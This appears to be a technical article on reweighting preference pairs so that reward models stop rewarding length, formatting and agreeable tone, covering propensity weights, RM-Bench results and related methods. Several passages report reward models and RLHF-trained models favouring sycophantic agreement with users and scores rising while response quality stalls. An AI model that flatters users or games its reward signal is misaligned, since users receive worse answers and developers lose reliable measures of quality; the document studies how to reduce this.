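# Weighting preference pairs so that reward models do not learn length, formatting or tone

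## Preference pairs and the surface features that predict their labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement, which costs too much to collect for every output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Errors in the scores therefore affect the responses that users read. Many reward models give higher scores to longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable responses even when the content is no better. Much of this bias comes from the training data, where these features partly predict which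 response a rater chose. Some remedies keep the data and change how much each example counts during training.

### The training loss and its weighted form

Reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label can come from a paid rater, from a user's vote or from another language model. To learn from such labels, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

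P(first response wins) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training searches for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which for a single pair means a low value of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both does not change the loss. A reward model can therefore learn only from differences between the two responses, including any systematic differences in form as well as differences in content.

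The weighted form gives each pair i its own non-negative weight wᵢ:

total loss = Σ wᵢ × [−log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ))]

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train reward models on this objective in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. The gradient from an unweighted pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome. The weight multiplies this gradient, so a weight of 2 has the same effect as including the pair twice, and a weight of 0 removes the pair. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not move the minimum, so only their relative sizes affect the solution.

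### Feature differences, aligned pairs and conflicting pairs

A surface feature is a measurable property of a response's form, such as its word count, its number of bullet points or a score for its tone. Before weighting pairs, one has to establish whether a feature predicts the label. Most preference datasets list the chosen response first, which makes this hard to test. The label is then the same in every row, so predicting that the first response wins is always correct, and no feature can improve on that prediction.

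The solution is to randomly choose which response in each pair comes first. The first response then wins about half the time, and we can compare the outcome with the feature difference, which is the first response's feature value minus the second's. If the feature has no bearing on the label, the first response wins half the time at every value of the difference. Any departure from one half means the feature helps predict the label. Random order also makes the win probabilities symmetric. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the difference and flips the outcome, so the probabilities that the first response wins when it is 50 words longer and when it is 50 words shorter must add up to one.

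A preference pair is aligned if the chosen response has more of the favoured surface feature than the rejected one, and conflicting if it has less. A pair with equal amounts is neither. The order of the responses does not affect this classification. The favoured direction depends on the dataset, though datasets usually favour longer responses.

In a set of 1,000 pairs where the longer response won 600 times, 600 pairs are aligned and 400 are conflicting. After coin flips decide the order within each pair, the longer response comes first in about 500 pairs and wins about 300 of them. The shorter response comes first in the other 500 and wins about 200. The first response therefore wins about 500 times, so position does not predict the label, while knowing which response is longer moves the odds from 50:50 to 60:40. A reward model that could detect only which response is longer would minimise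 its loss by scoring the longer one log(600/400), or about 0.41 points, higher, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. Its average loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.673. This gain is small, but the loss does not distinguish it from a gain based on the responses' content.

### How strong the pattern is

The standard figures for length come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which counted how often the longer response won in three open datasets, then trained an ordinary reward model on each. For each prompt in a test set, it correlated the lengths of eight responses with the model's scores, then averaged the correlations.

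| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Reward-length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to open questions) | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on StackExchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (assistant dialogues) | Prompts designed to produce a better and a worse answer | 63.1% | 0.67 |

A mild length imbalance in the labels became a strong dependence on length in the scores. However, WebGPT has the weakest imbalance and the highest correlation. Its reward model was also the least accurate, at 61.5% compared with 70% and 80% for the other two. One plausible reading is that length matters most where the content is hardest to judge. Consistent with this, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's score gap over several epochs and found that most gaps stayed near zero. The large correct gaps came mainly from aligned pairs,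 and the large wrong ones came overwhelmingly from conflicting pairs. Length imbalance does not fully explain the correlation, since balancing the pairs by length did not remove it in every dataset.

Reward models built on newer base models show the same split. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which the chosen response is longer in 58% of test pairs. A standard reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 80.7% of the aligned pairs correctly but only 56.9% of the conflicting pairs. With Gemma2-9B the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter slightly below chance. The overall accuracies, 70.1% and 66.4%, hide the poor results on conflicting pairs because most test pairs are aligned.

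Formatting also predicts which response is preferred. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found lists in 38.8% of preferred responses and 31.7% of the others, using about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. Formatting predicts GPT-4's labels more strongly than human ones. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that GPT-4 judges, 42.8% of preferred responses contained bold text, against 16.8% of the others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used training set for reward models. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

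Bharadwaj's group then rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while holding the rest as steady as possible. They correlated the difference in each feature with the preferences of people and of reward models. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people slightly disfavoured these features when little else differed, while the reward model favoured them.

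Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn to prefer a format from a small number of training pairs. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the target format. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one contained a list or bold text. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and tested it on 200 other pairs that differed only in format. Without the added pairs, the model favoured the list version in 51% of the tests. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

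In that experiment, every injected pair was aligned and the baseline contained no conflicting pairs to offset them, so a tiny share of the dataset provided all the evidence about lists. For any feature, the ratio of aligned to conflicting pairs is therefore a better warning sign than the feature's share of the dataset. The baseline model was also biased towards bold text even though its preference data contained none. Some of that bias must come from outside the preference data, perhaps from the pretrained language model, so weighting the pairs cannot target it, because weights cannot be fitted to a pattern that the pairs do not contain.

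### Tone and agreement with the user

Tone is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade responses in three human preference datasets from 0 (strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the figures for length.

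Much of this preference is legitimate. For valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which a good answer should challenge, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting such subsets separately, and their results support this, since a single weight for agreeable tone would treat warranted and unwarranted agreement alike.

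Reward models do learn some unwarranted agreement with users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model that ranks the right answer first stops doing so once the user suggests a different one. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was 51.0% on a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K mathematics problems and 11.7% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. But preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy in the finished assistant. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each training stage. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and most of the behaviour was present beforehand. Better weights on preference pairs could therefore remove at most the sycophancy that preference training adds.

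### Three reasons for the same pattern

Raters may simply like the surface feature that predicts their labels. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning responses in clinical comparisons were systematically longer but not correspondingly safer. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested list formatting more cleanly by keeping the content nearly fixed, and found that people picked the structured version about as often as the reward models did. This preference is an error in a reward model meant to measure correctness, but a model meant to predict what users enjoy should keep it.

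A feature may also accompany quality, as a by-product of something that raters have good reason to value. A thorough explanation with supporting evidence takes more words than a vague one, so Zhao and colleagues concede that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. The same applies to the agreeable answers to valid claims.

A surface feature can also predict the label because of how the pairs were built, even if no rater had a view about it. In the RLCD pairs, for example, both responses were generated automatically, with additions to the prompts such as a request for unhelpful output on the rejected side. Any effect of those instructions on length therefore became associated with the labels. Greater length can also predict rejection. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes pairs from small, weak models in which the chosen responses are generally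 shorter, possibly because the weak models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The Tülu 3 preference data, by comparison, are nearly balanced in length, with an average of 443.9 tokens (word fragments) for chosen responses and 441.3 for rejected ones.

The labels alone are not enough to determine which of these reasons applies. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are known, and structurally relevant otherwise. Nobody observes the true reward, and they note that preference data cannot fully identify the underlying causal division. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the longer response would win 600 times whichever of the three reasons applied, but a weighted reward model would perform differently in each case. Telling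 the reasons apart requires outside evidence, such as rewritten responses, expert judgements of correctness or records of how the pairs were created.

### RM-Bench: a test with style and correctness pulled apart

Held-out pairs from the same dataset share its bias, so a reward model can score well on them by relying on the surface features that a developer wants it to ignore. Many reward-model benchmarks have a related flaw. They take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so the strong model's style is correlated with the correct label. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by varying style and correctness independently. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

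For most prompts, both the correct and the incorrect response come from GPT-4o. In the chat portion, a prompt makes the model insert factual errors into a good answer, and human annotators check both versions. In mathematics and code, the pair is one right and one wrong answer from repeated attempts, verified against known solutions or by running tests. GPT-4o then rewrites every response so that it exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown such as headings and bullet points. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown versions more than 400. Combining each style of the correct (chosen) response with each style of the incorrect (rejected) one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

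| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

If length and Markdown are the favoured features, the Easy split contains aligned pairs, the Hard split contains conflicting pairs, and the Normal split contains pairs whose responses share a style. A reward model that relied only on style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

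Of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, with 28.4% on the Hard comparisons in mathematics. Ordinary training on the Skywork pairs still produces a similar pattern. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on these pairs without weighting them, and it scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% on the three levels. They also mention a more expensive alternative, a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs, with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting.

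Hard accuracy rises when a reward model stops relying on style, but also when it starts to penalise length and Markdown, which is over-correction if raters did not penalise them. The Easy split helps to distinguish these two cases. In the 2024 results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on Hard, far above the Skywork model, but only 57.5% on Easy and 67.6% on Normal, so its scores tended to favour the plainer response.

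## Propensity weights and density-ratio weights

A developer who wants a reward model to ignore length can give less weight to pairs whose label is easy to predict from length, and more to pairs whose label goes against length. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by making each pair's weight proportional to one divided by its surface propensity, which is the probability of the pair's observed label given only its feature difference. In the set of 1,000 pairs where the longer response won 600 times, the surface propensity is 0.6 for an aligned pair and 0.4 for a conflicting pair.

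Any constant of proportionality leads to the same solution, but one choice makes the weights easier to read. A stabilised weight has the overall probability of the label in its numerator. With the two responses in random order, that probability is 0.5:

weight = 0.5 / P(label | feature difference)

A pair gets a weight of 1 if its feature difference does not help to predict its label.

### Why the weights break the link

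Let y be the label (whether the first response won or lost) and d the feature difference. The share of training pairs with a given combination of the two is p(d) × P(y | d). Multiplying this share by the weight gives

p(d) × P(y | d) × 0.5 / P(y | d) = 0.5 × p(d)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so wins and losses for the first response carry equal total weight at every value of the feature difference d. The label is therefore independent of d in the weighted data. Summing over the two outcomes gives p(d), so the weights average 1 at every value of d and leave the distribution of feature differences unchanged. For example, large length gaps are as common after weighting as before.

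The derivation requires positivity, which means that both outcomes have a non-zero probability wherever there are data. If responses that were 500 words longer always won, there would be no conflicting pairs with that length difference to weight up. When conflicting pairs are rare, their weights become very large, a problem that clipping and overlap weights address.

In the running example, the calculation looks like this:

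| First response | Outcome for the first response | Pairs | Surface propensity | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Wins | 300 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Longer | Loses | 200 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Shorter | Wins | 200 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Shorter | Loses | 300 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 250 |

The 600 aligned pairs now carry a total weight of 500, and so do the 400 conflicting pairs. A reward model whose only input is which response is longer would minimise its loss by scoring the two equally, instead of scoring the longer one 0.41 points higher. This doesn't establish whether a reward model that also uses the content would lose its length bias.

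Real length gaps vary in size, and the weights vary with them. Suppose that each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning:

| Length gap | Weight if the longer response won | Weight if the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 100 words | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| 300 words | 0.65 | 2.16 |
| 600 words | 0.55 | 6.01 |

The two columns behave differently because the weight equals 0.5 + 0.5e⁻ˢ, where s is the log-odds that the surface feature gives to the observed label. An aligned pair's weight stays above 0.5 however predictable the pair is, while a conflicting pair's weight has no upper limit. Inverse-propensity weighting therefore works mainly by amplifying conflicting pairs and does little to remove aligned ones.

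### The same weight as a density ratio

A density-ratio weight is the probability of a pair under a target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. A natural target keeps the overall distribution of labels and that of feature differences, but makes the two independent. The ratio is then

p(y) p(d) / p(y, d) = p(y) / P(y | d) = 0.5 / P(y | d)

which is the stabilised weight again. The two names describe the same number, but the ratio suggests a second way to estimate it.

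A classifier can estimate the weights by comparing the dataset with a copy whose labels have been shuffled among its pairs. Shuffling gives each feature difference a random label, so the copy is a sample from the target distribution. The classifier is trained to distinguish the original records from the shuffled ones, using only the label and the feature difference. If both sets are the same size and the classifier gives a record a probability q of being shuffled, the estimated weight is q / (1 − q). In the running example, the original data have 600 aligned pairs and the shuffled copy has about 500, so the classifier should give an aligned record a probability of 500/1,100, or 0.45, which makes its weight 0.83. For a conflicting record, the probability is 500/900, or 0.56, and the weight is 1.25.

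This procedure fails if the chosen response always comes first, because shuffling then changes nothing. The classifier also needs to consider the label and the feature difference jointly. Shuffling preserves the separate distribution of each, so a logistic regression with one term for the label and one for the difference can't distinguish the shuffled data from the original. Adding their product as a term helps, but the log of the true weight is a curved function of that product even when the labels follow a logistic model exactly.

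Ordinary win-or-lose labels are simpler to model directly. The classifier is more useful when raters give graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", because it removes the need to model the full distribution of grades at each feature difference.

### Estimating the weights

The surface model, which predicts the label from the feature difference, should contain only features that the reward model ought to ignore. If it included a measure of correctness, and the correct answer won 80% of the time, pairs where the correct answer won would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.63, and pairs where it lost would get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The correct answer would then win exactly half the time in the weighted data, and the labelling errors would carry as much total weight as the sound labels. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever a surface feature is correlated with quality.

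The scale of each feature also matters. A difference in log word count treats a pair of responses with 50 and 100 words the same as a pair with 500 and 1,000, which may describe how raters respond to length better than a raw difference does. Length may also predict the label more strongly in chat than in code, in which case each type of prompt needs its own length coefficient.

With one feature that takes a few values, the developer can count wins at each value and use the observed proportions. This fails for exact word counts, because most differences occur only once and the observed proportion is then 0 or 1. A logistic model shares information between nearby values:

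P(first response wins | d) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference in one surface feature between the two responses. The model is a Bradley-Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of surface features. It has no intercept because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. For the same reason, squared differences and the type of prompt cannot enter the model on their own, although either can multiply a term that changes sign when the responses are swapped. A decision-tree model does not have this symmetry built in, but the developer can impose it by running the model on both orders and averaging the first probability with one minus the second.

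Cross-fitting prevents the surface model from predicting labels it was trained on. The developer splits the pairs into, say, five folds, fits the model on four and computes propensities for the fifth, then repeats this for each fold. Without this step, a flexible model partly memorises the labels. It then gives the observed labels propensities that are too high, so conflicting pairs get weights that are too low. Pairs that share a prompt should go into the same fold, since they often share a response. With tens of thousands of pairs and three or four coefficients, cross-fitting changes little, but it matters for trees and neural networks.

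The next step is to check calibration, meaning that among pairs with a predicted probability of 0.7, the first response should win about 70% of the time. This matters because the weights depend on the probabilities themselves, and a surface model can rank pairs well but still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time in some set of pairs, but the model predicts 90%. Aligned pairs then get a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.63, while conflicting pairs get 5 instead of 2.5. The shorter response wins 69% of the weighted comparisons, so the model's overconfidence has reversed the length bias. Multiplying all the predicted log-odds by one constant, fitted on held-out pairs, often corrects such overconfidence.

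The last step is to check the balance of the weighted data. The average weight should be close to 1 (in the overconfident example it is 1.44), and the aligned and conflicting pairs should have equal total weight. The balance should also hold within each stratum, a subset of pairs with similar surface features, because opposite imbalances can cancel out in the totals. Suppose the longer response wins 52% of 500 pairs with small length gaps and 68% of 500 pairs with large ones. Overall it wins 60%, so weighting the pairs it wins by 0.83 and the pairs it loses by 1.25 gives each group a total weight of 500. But the shorter response now has 58% of the weight among the small gaps, and the longer one has 59% among the large gaps. A stricter check fits a new, more flexible surface model to the weighted pairs and tests whether it predicts held-out labels better than chance.

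### Propensity as the probability of treatment

The word propensity comes from causal inference. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given characteristics measured beforehand. In a randomised trial, the experimenter knows this probability. In an observational study, older patients may be more likely to get a drug, so a simple comparison of outcomes would mix the drug's effect with that of age.

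Inverse weighting handles this by the same algebra as above. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that weighting each patient by the inverse probability of the treatment received creates a "pseudo-population" in which treatment is independent of the measured characteristics. For preference pairs, the label corresponds to the treatment and the feature difference to the patient's characteristics.

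Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among people with the same propensity score, the measured characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, however many characteristics there are. The theorem also applies to preference pairs, so a developer with ten surface features can group pairs by a single number, the predicted probability that the first response wins. Within a narrow group, the feature differences should have about the same distribution whether the first response won or lost, and the developer can check this as another test of balance.

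The causal conclusion does not carry over to preference data. In a medical study, weighting helps to estimate how treatment changes a third variable, the outcome, provided that no unmeasured characteristic affects both. In preference data, the label that plays the part of the treatment is also what the reward model has to predict, so there is no separate outcome. The weights make the label independent of length whether the original association arose because raters like length, because length accompanies quality, or because of how the pairs were constructed, so they provide no evidence about which explanation is true.

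### Propensity as the probability of being observed

In a second tradition, "propensity" means the chance that a record enters the data. This use goes back to survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to estimate a population total when some units are more likely to be sampled than others. As De Waal and Scholtus (2023) summarise it in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, each unit gets a weight inversely proportional to its probability of inclusion, which must be known and above zero. For example, a firm with a 1 in 50 chance of selection represents 50 firms.

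*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied propensity weighting to search engines. Users click mostly on results near the top of the page, partly because they never look at the rest. In the simplest version, a user clicks on a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and the chance of examination depends only on its position. If users examine the fifth result 20% of the time, 100 relevant results in that position produce about 20 clicks. Giving each click a weight of 5 restores the total to about 100. The method needs propensities only for the results that users clicked, and a small experiment that moves random results to the top can estimate them.

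Recent work on reward models uses propensity in this sense. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train on signals such as whether a user copied a response. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational reply, so a missing copy says little about quality in open dialogue. Their propensity is the probability that a user acts on a response. They simulated such feedback from three labelled datasets and measured R², the share of variation in the true preferences that each reward model explained:

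| Dataset | No correction | Plain inverse-propensity weights | ImplicitRM, the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting improved results on one dataset, barely changed them on another and worsened them on the third. The paper's explanation is that the weighted baseline still treats every response that nobody copied as bad. Even correct weights cannot fix this, because a response can be good without being copied. ImplicitRM instead estimates both how likely each uncopied response is to be good and how likely the user was to act.

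*CausalRM*, by largely the same group (Wang, Pan and colleagues), weights training examples by the probability that a user gives feedback on a response, because users give feedback more often when they feel strongly. It reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, for language models trained with the resulting rewards. The method also corrects for noisy feedback, so these gains do not show the effect of the weights alone.

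None of these methods would change the running example, because all 1,000 pairs have a label. Each pair therefore has an observation propensity of 1, so all the weights are equal and the longer response still wins 600 times. A dataset of voluntary votes could have both missing feedback and an imbalance like this one. The developer would then first weight for missing feedback, fit the surface model to the weighted data, and multiply each pair's missing-feedback weight by its weight from the surface model.

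### The nuisance-randomised distribution

The closest formal precedent for weighting by surface propensity comes from research on image and text classifiers. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies nuisances, which are variables that predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. In its example of classifying cows and penguins, most photographs of cows show grass and most of penguins show snow, so the background predicts the animal in most photographs but would be misleading for a cow in snow.

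They consider a family of distributions that differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label. Within it they define the nuisance-randomised distribution, in which either animal is equally likely to appear on either background. With y for the label, z for the nuisance and x for the full input, it is

p(x | y, z) × p(z) × p(y)

The first factor, the distribution of inputs given the animal and the background, is the same as in training. The other two make the animal and the background independent. Weighting each training example by p(y) / P(y | z) makes the training data match this distribution. For preference pairs, x is the prompt with its two responses, y is the winner, z is the feature difference and p(y) is 0.5, so the formula gives the stabilised weight, 0.5 / P(y | z).

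In this framework, the weights change how often each combination of label and feature difference occurs, but not the distribution of content within each combination, a point the short derivation omits. This weighting suits patterns that come from how someone built the dataset, since another dataset could easily lack them. It suits length less well when good answers are longer because they contain more evidence. The reward model then trains on data weighted to make length and quality unrelated, but has to score responses in which they are related.

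Puli and colleagues use a method with two steps. The first either weights the existing data or generates new data. The second restricts what the classifier can represent, because features that mix the label with the nuisance can remain predictive after weighting.

*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by an overlapping group, shows why the developer has to name the surface feature. They prove that for any learning algorithm that receives only inputs and labels, there is a family of distributions in which the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one member, while a predictor based on the nuisance-randomised distribution would be 90% accurate on every member. Knowledge of the nuisance therefore has to come from outside the training data.

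Sometimes that knowledge is a simple measurement. In natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the share of words the two sentences have in common can serve as the nuisance. When no such measurement exists, Puli and colleagues destroy the meaning of the input, for instance by shuffling short sequences of words, and predict the label from what remains. For preference pairs, this would preserve length and vocabulary without requiring anyone to list the features to control for. It would also preserve any sign of quality in word choice, so the weights would suppress that too.

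They also bound the error introduced by using propensities from one source in place of those from another, and the same argument covers errors in a fitted surface model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the propensities and m the root-mean-square of the reciprocals of the estimated propensities, with both averages taken over the nuisance-randomised distribution. The sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in the intended and actual weighted distributions is then at most m × ε. With propensities near 0.6 and 0.4, m is about 2.1, so an ε of 0.02 gives a bound of about 0.04. With propensities near 0.9 and 0.1, m is about 7.1 and the bound rises to about 0.14, so a stronger surface pattern requires a more accurate surface model.

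### Density ratios for a changed policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a density ratio to account for changes in the language model during training, rather than to target a surface feature. In RLHF, the reward model learns from responses that the original language model generated. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, its responses become less like those examples and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The scores keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls.

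Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current language model would be likely to write:

weight = [π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that a language model gives to a response for the prompt. The full ratio also contains the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response, but this cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses therefore does not change the weight. If two raters see the same two responses and disagree, their records get equal weights, whereas surface propensities of 0.6 and 0.4 would give them weights of 0.83 and 1.25. The correction can change which responses count most in training the reward model, for example by favouring long ones if the language model has become wordier, but it does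 not change the balance of votes on any given pair.

The correction works well for its own purpose. On a summarisation task with the small language model Pythia 1B, summaries from ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model in place of humans. Retraining the reward model once with the weights raised this to 71.4%, and a second round raised it to 73.6%, without new labels. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% over the same two rounds. Each weight is a ratio of probabilities multiplied over every token in two responses, so it can be extreme, and Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep training stable. Surface propensities depend on a few measured features and usually need much less flattening.

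### Use on preference pairs so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to estimate surface propensities for preference pairs and train a reward model with textbook inverse-propensity weights. Searches of the preprint literature returned only related methods, although similar work could exist under another name. The case for using these weights on preference data therefore rests on the derivation and on results from other tasks, such as classifying the bird photographs and chest X-rays that Puli's group used.

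Developers have mostly tried other remedies for length bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with a loss term proportional to response length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts the reward model's scores after training. The earlier remedies it surveys include softened labels, ensembles of reward models, and separate outputs for length and quality.

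*Patterning in Practice* comes closer, since Wang and colleagues reweight existing preference pairs to reduce length and formatting bias. However, they derive each pair's weight from its measured effect on the reward model's benchmark losses, not from a surface propensity.

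## What a reward model learns from weighted pairs

Inverse-propensity weights make the label independent of length in the weighted data, but this does not guarantee that a reward model trained on those data will score responses independently of their length. Depending on how quality, length and the raters' choices are related, the model may still reward length, penalise it, or ignore it as intended.

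### How weights shift the best score difference

Take one prompt and two responses in a fixed order. Let p be the probability that a rater who has read both prefers the first. The pair gets a weight of w₁ if the first response wins and w₀ if it loses. If Δ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second, the expected loss on this pair is

p × w₁ × [−log σ(Δ)] + (1 − p) × w₀ × [−log σ(−Δ)]

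A fully flexible model, one that can choose Δ separately for every pair, minimises this when σ(Δ) equals p × w₁ / [p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀]. In log-odds, that is

best Δ = log[p / (1 − p)] + log(w₁ / w₀)

The first term is the log-odds of the raters' choice, which unweighted training would also recover. Weighting adds the log of the ratio of the pair's weight under one label to its weight under the opposite label. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change the best Δ for that pair, but a model with limited capacity would then fit this pair more closely and other pairs less closely.

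With inverse-propensity weights, w₁ / w₀ is the probability that the first response loses given its feature difference, divided by the probability that it wins. The result is therefore

best Δ = log-odds given both full responses − log-odds given the surface features alone

In the set of 1,000 pairs where the longer response won 600 times, the surface log-odds are 0.41 in favour of the longer response. If raters prefer one particular longer response 80% of the time, the log-odds for that response are 1.39. Weighting lowers the best-fitting score difference to 0.98, which corresponds to a preference of 73%.

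A real reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot fit each Δ independently. This restriction does no harm if the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the surface model is a logistic regression on the length difference. The best weighted score is then the ordinary score minus a fixed amount per word. With unlimited data, weighting would therefore give the same result as the simple length penalty that Zhao and colleagues use as a baseline.

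By Bayes' rule, the best Δ is also the log of the ratio between how common the pair's content is among wins and how common it is among losses with the same feature difference. The reward does not depend on length only if the content is equally strong evidence about the winner at every length difference.

### Three cases with known answers

Simple examples with known quality show when this happens. Let q be +1 if the first response is better and −1 if it is worse, and let z be +1 if it is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The calculations below assume unlimited data and a reward model that can detect both quality and length.

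| | Raters like length | Better answers are longer | Quality and length are independent given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds that the first response wins | 2q + z | 2q | 2q + 0.41z |
| Pairs where the better response is longer | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Pairs where the longer response wins | 61.1% | 72.8% | 60% |
| Log-odds from length alone | 0.45z | 0.99z | 0.41z |
| Best score difference after weighting | 2q + 0.55z | 2q − 0.99z | 2q |
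| Weighted share where the better response is longer | 42% | 66% | 50% |

Quality and length are unrelated here, but raters favor longer responses as well as better ones. At fixed quality, length adds 1 to the log-odds that a rater prefers a response. The surface propensity of an aligned pair is 0.611, which is only 0.45 in log-odds, so the weights remove less than half of the length preference.

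The example violates the premise that length has the same effect on the log-odds whether or not the model includes quality. A better response wins 95% of the time when it is longer and 73% when it is shorter, while a worse response wins 27% and 5% of the time. Averaging over quality gives 61% for longer responses and 39% for shorter ones, a smaller difference in log-odds than at either level of quality. After weighting, the longer response wins exactly half the time, but only because the weights make it the better response in 42% of pairs, so a reward model that can measure quality still learns to reward length.

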